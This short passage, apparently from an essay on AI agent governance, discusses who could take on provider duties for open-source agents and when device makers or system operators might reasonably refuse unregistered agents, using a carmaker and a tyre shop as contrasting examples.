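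If a company offers an open-source agent as a service, it could take on the provider's duties. If someone runs the agent at home, device makers and the operators of the systems it acts on may be the only ones able to stop it, and they might respond by refusing every unregistered agent. A carmaker would have good reason to do so for commands that move a car, but a tyre shop would have much less reason to refuse a student's program that only checks whether a 9:00 appointment is free.
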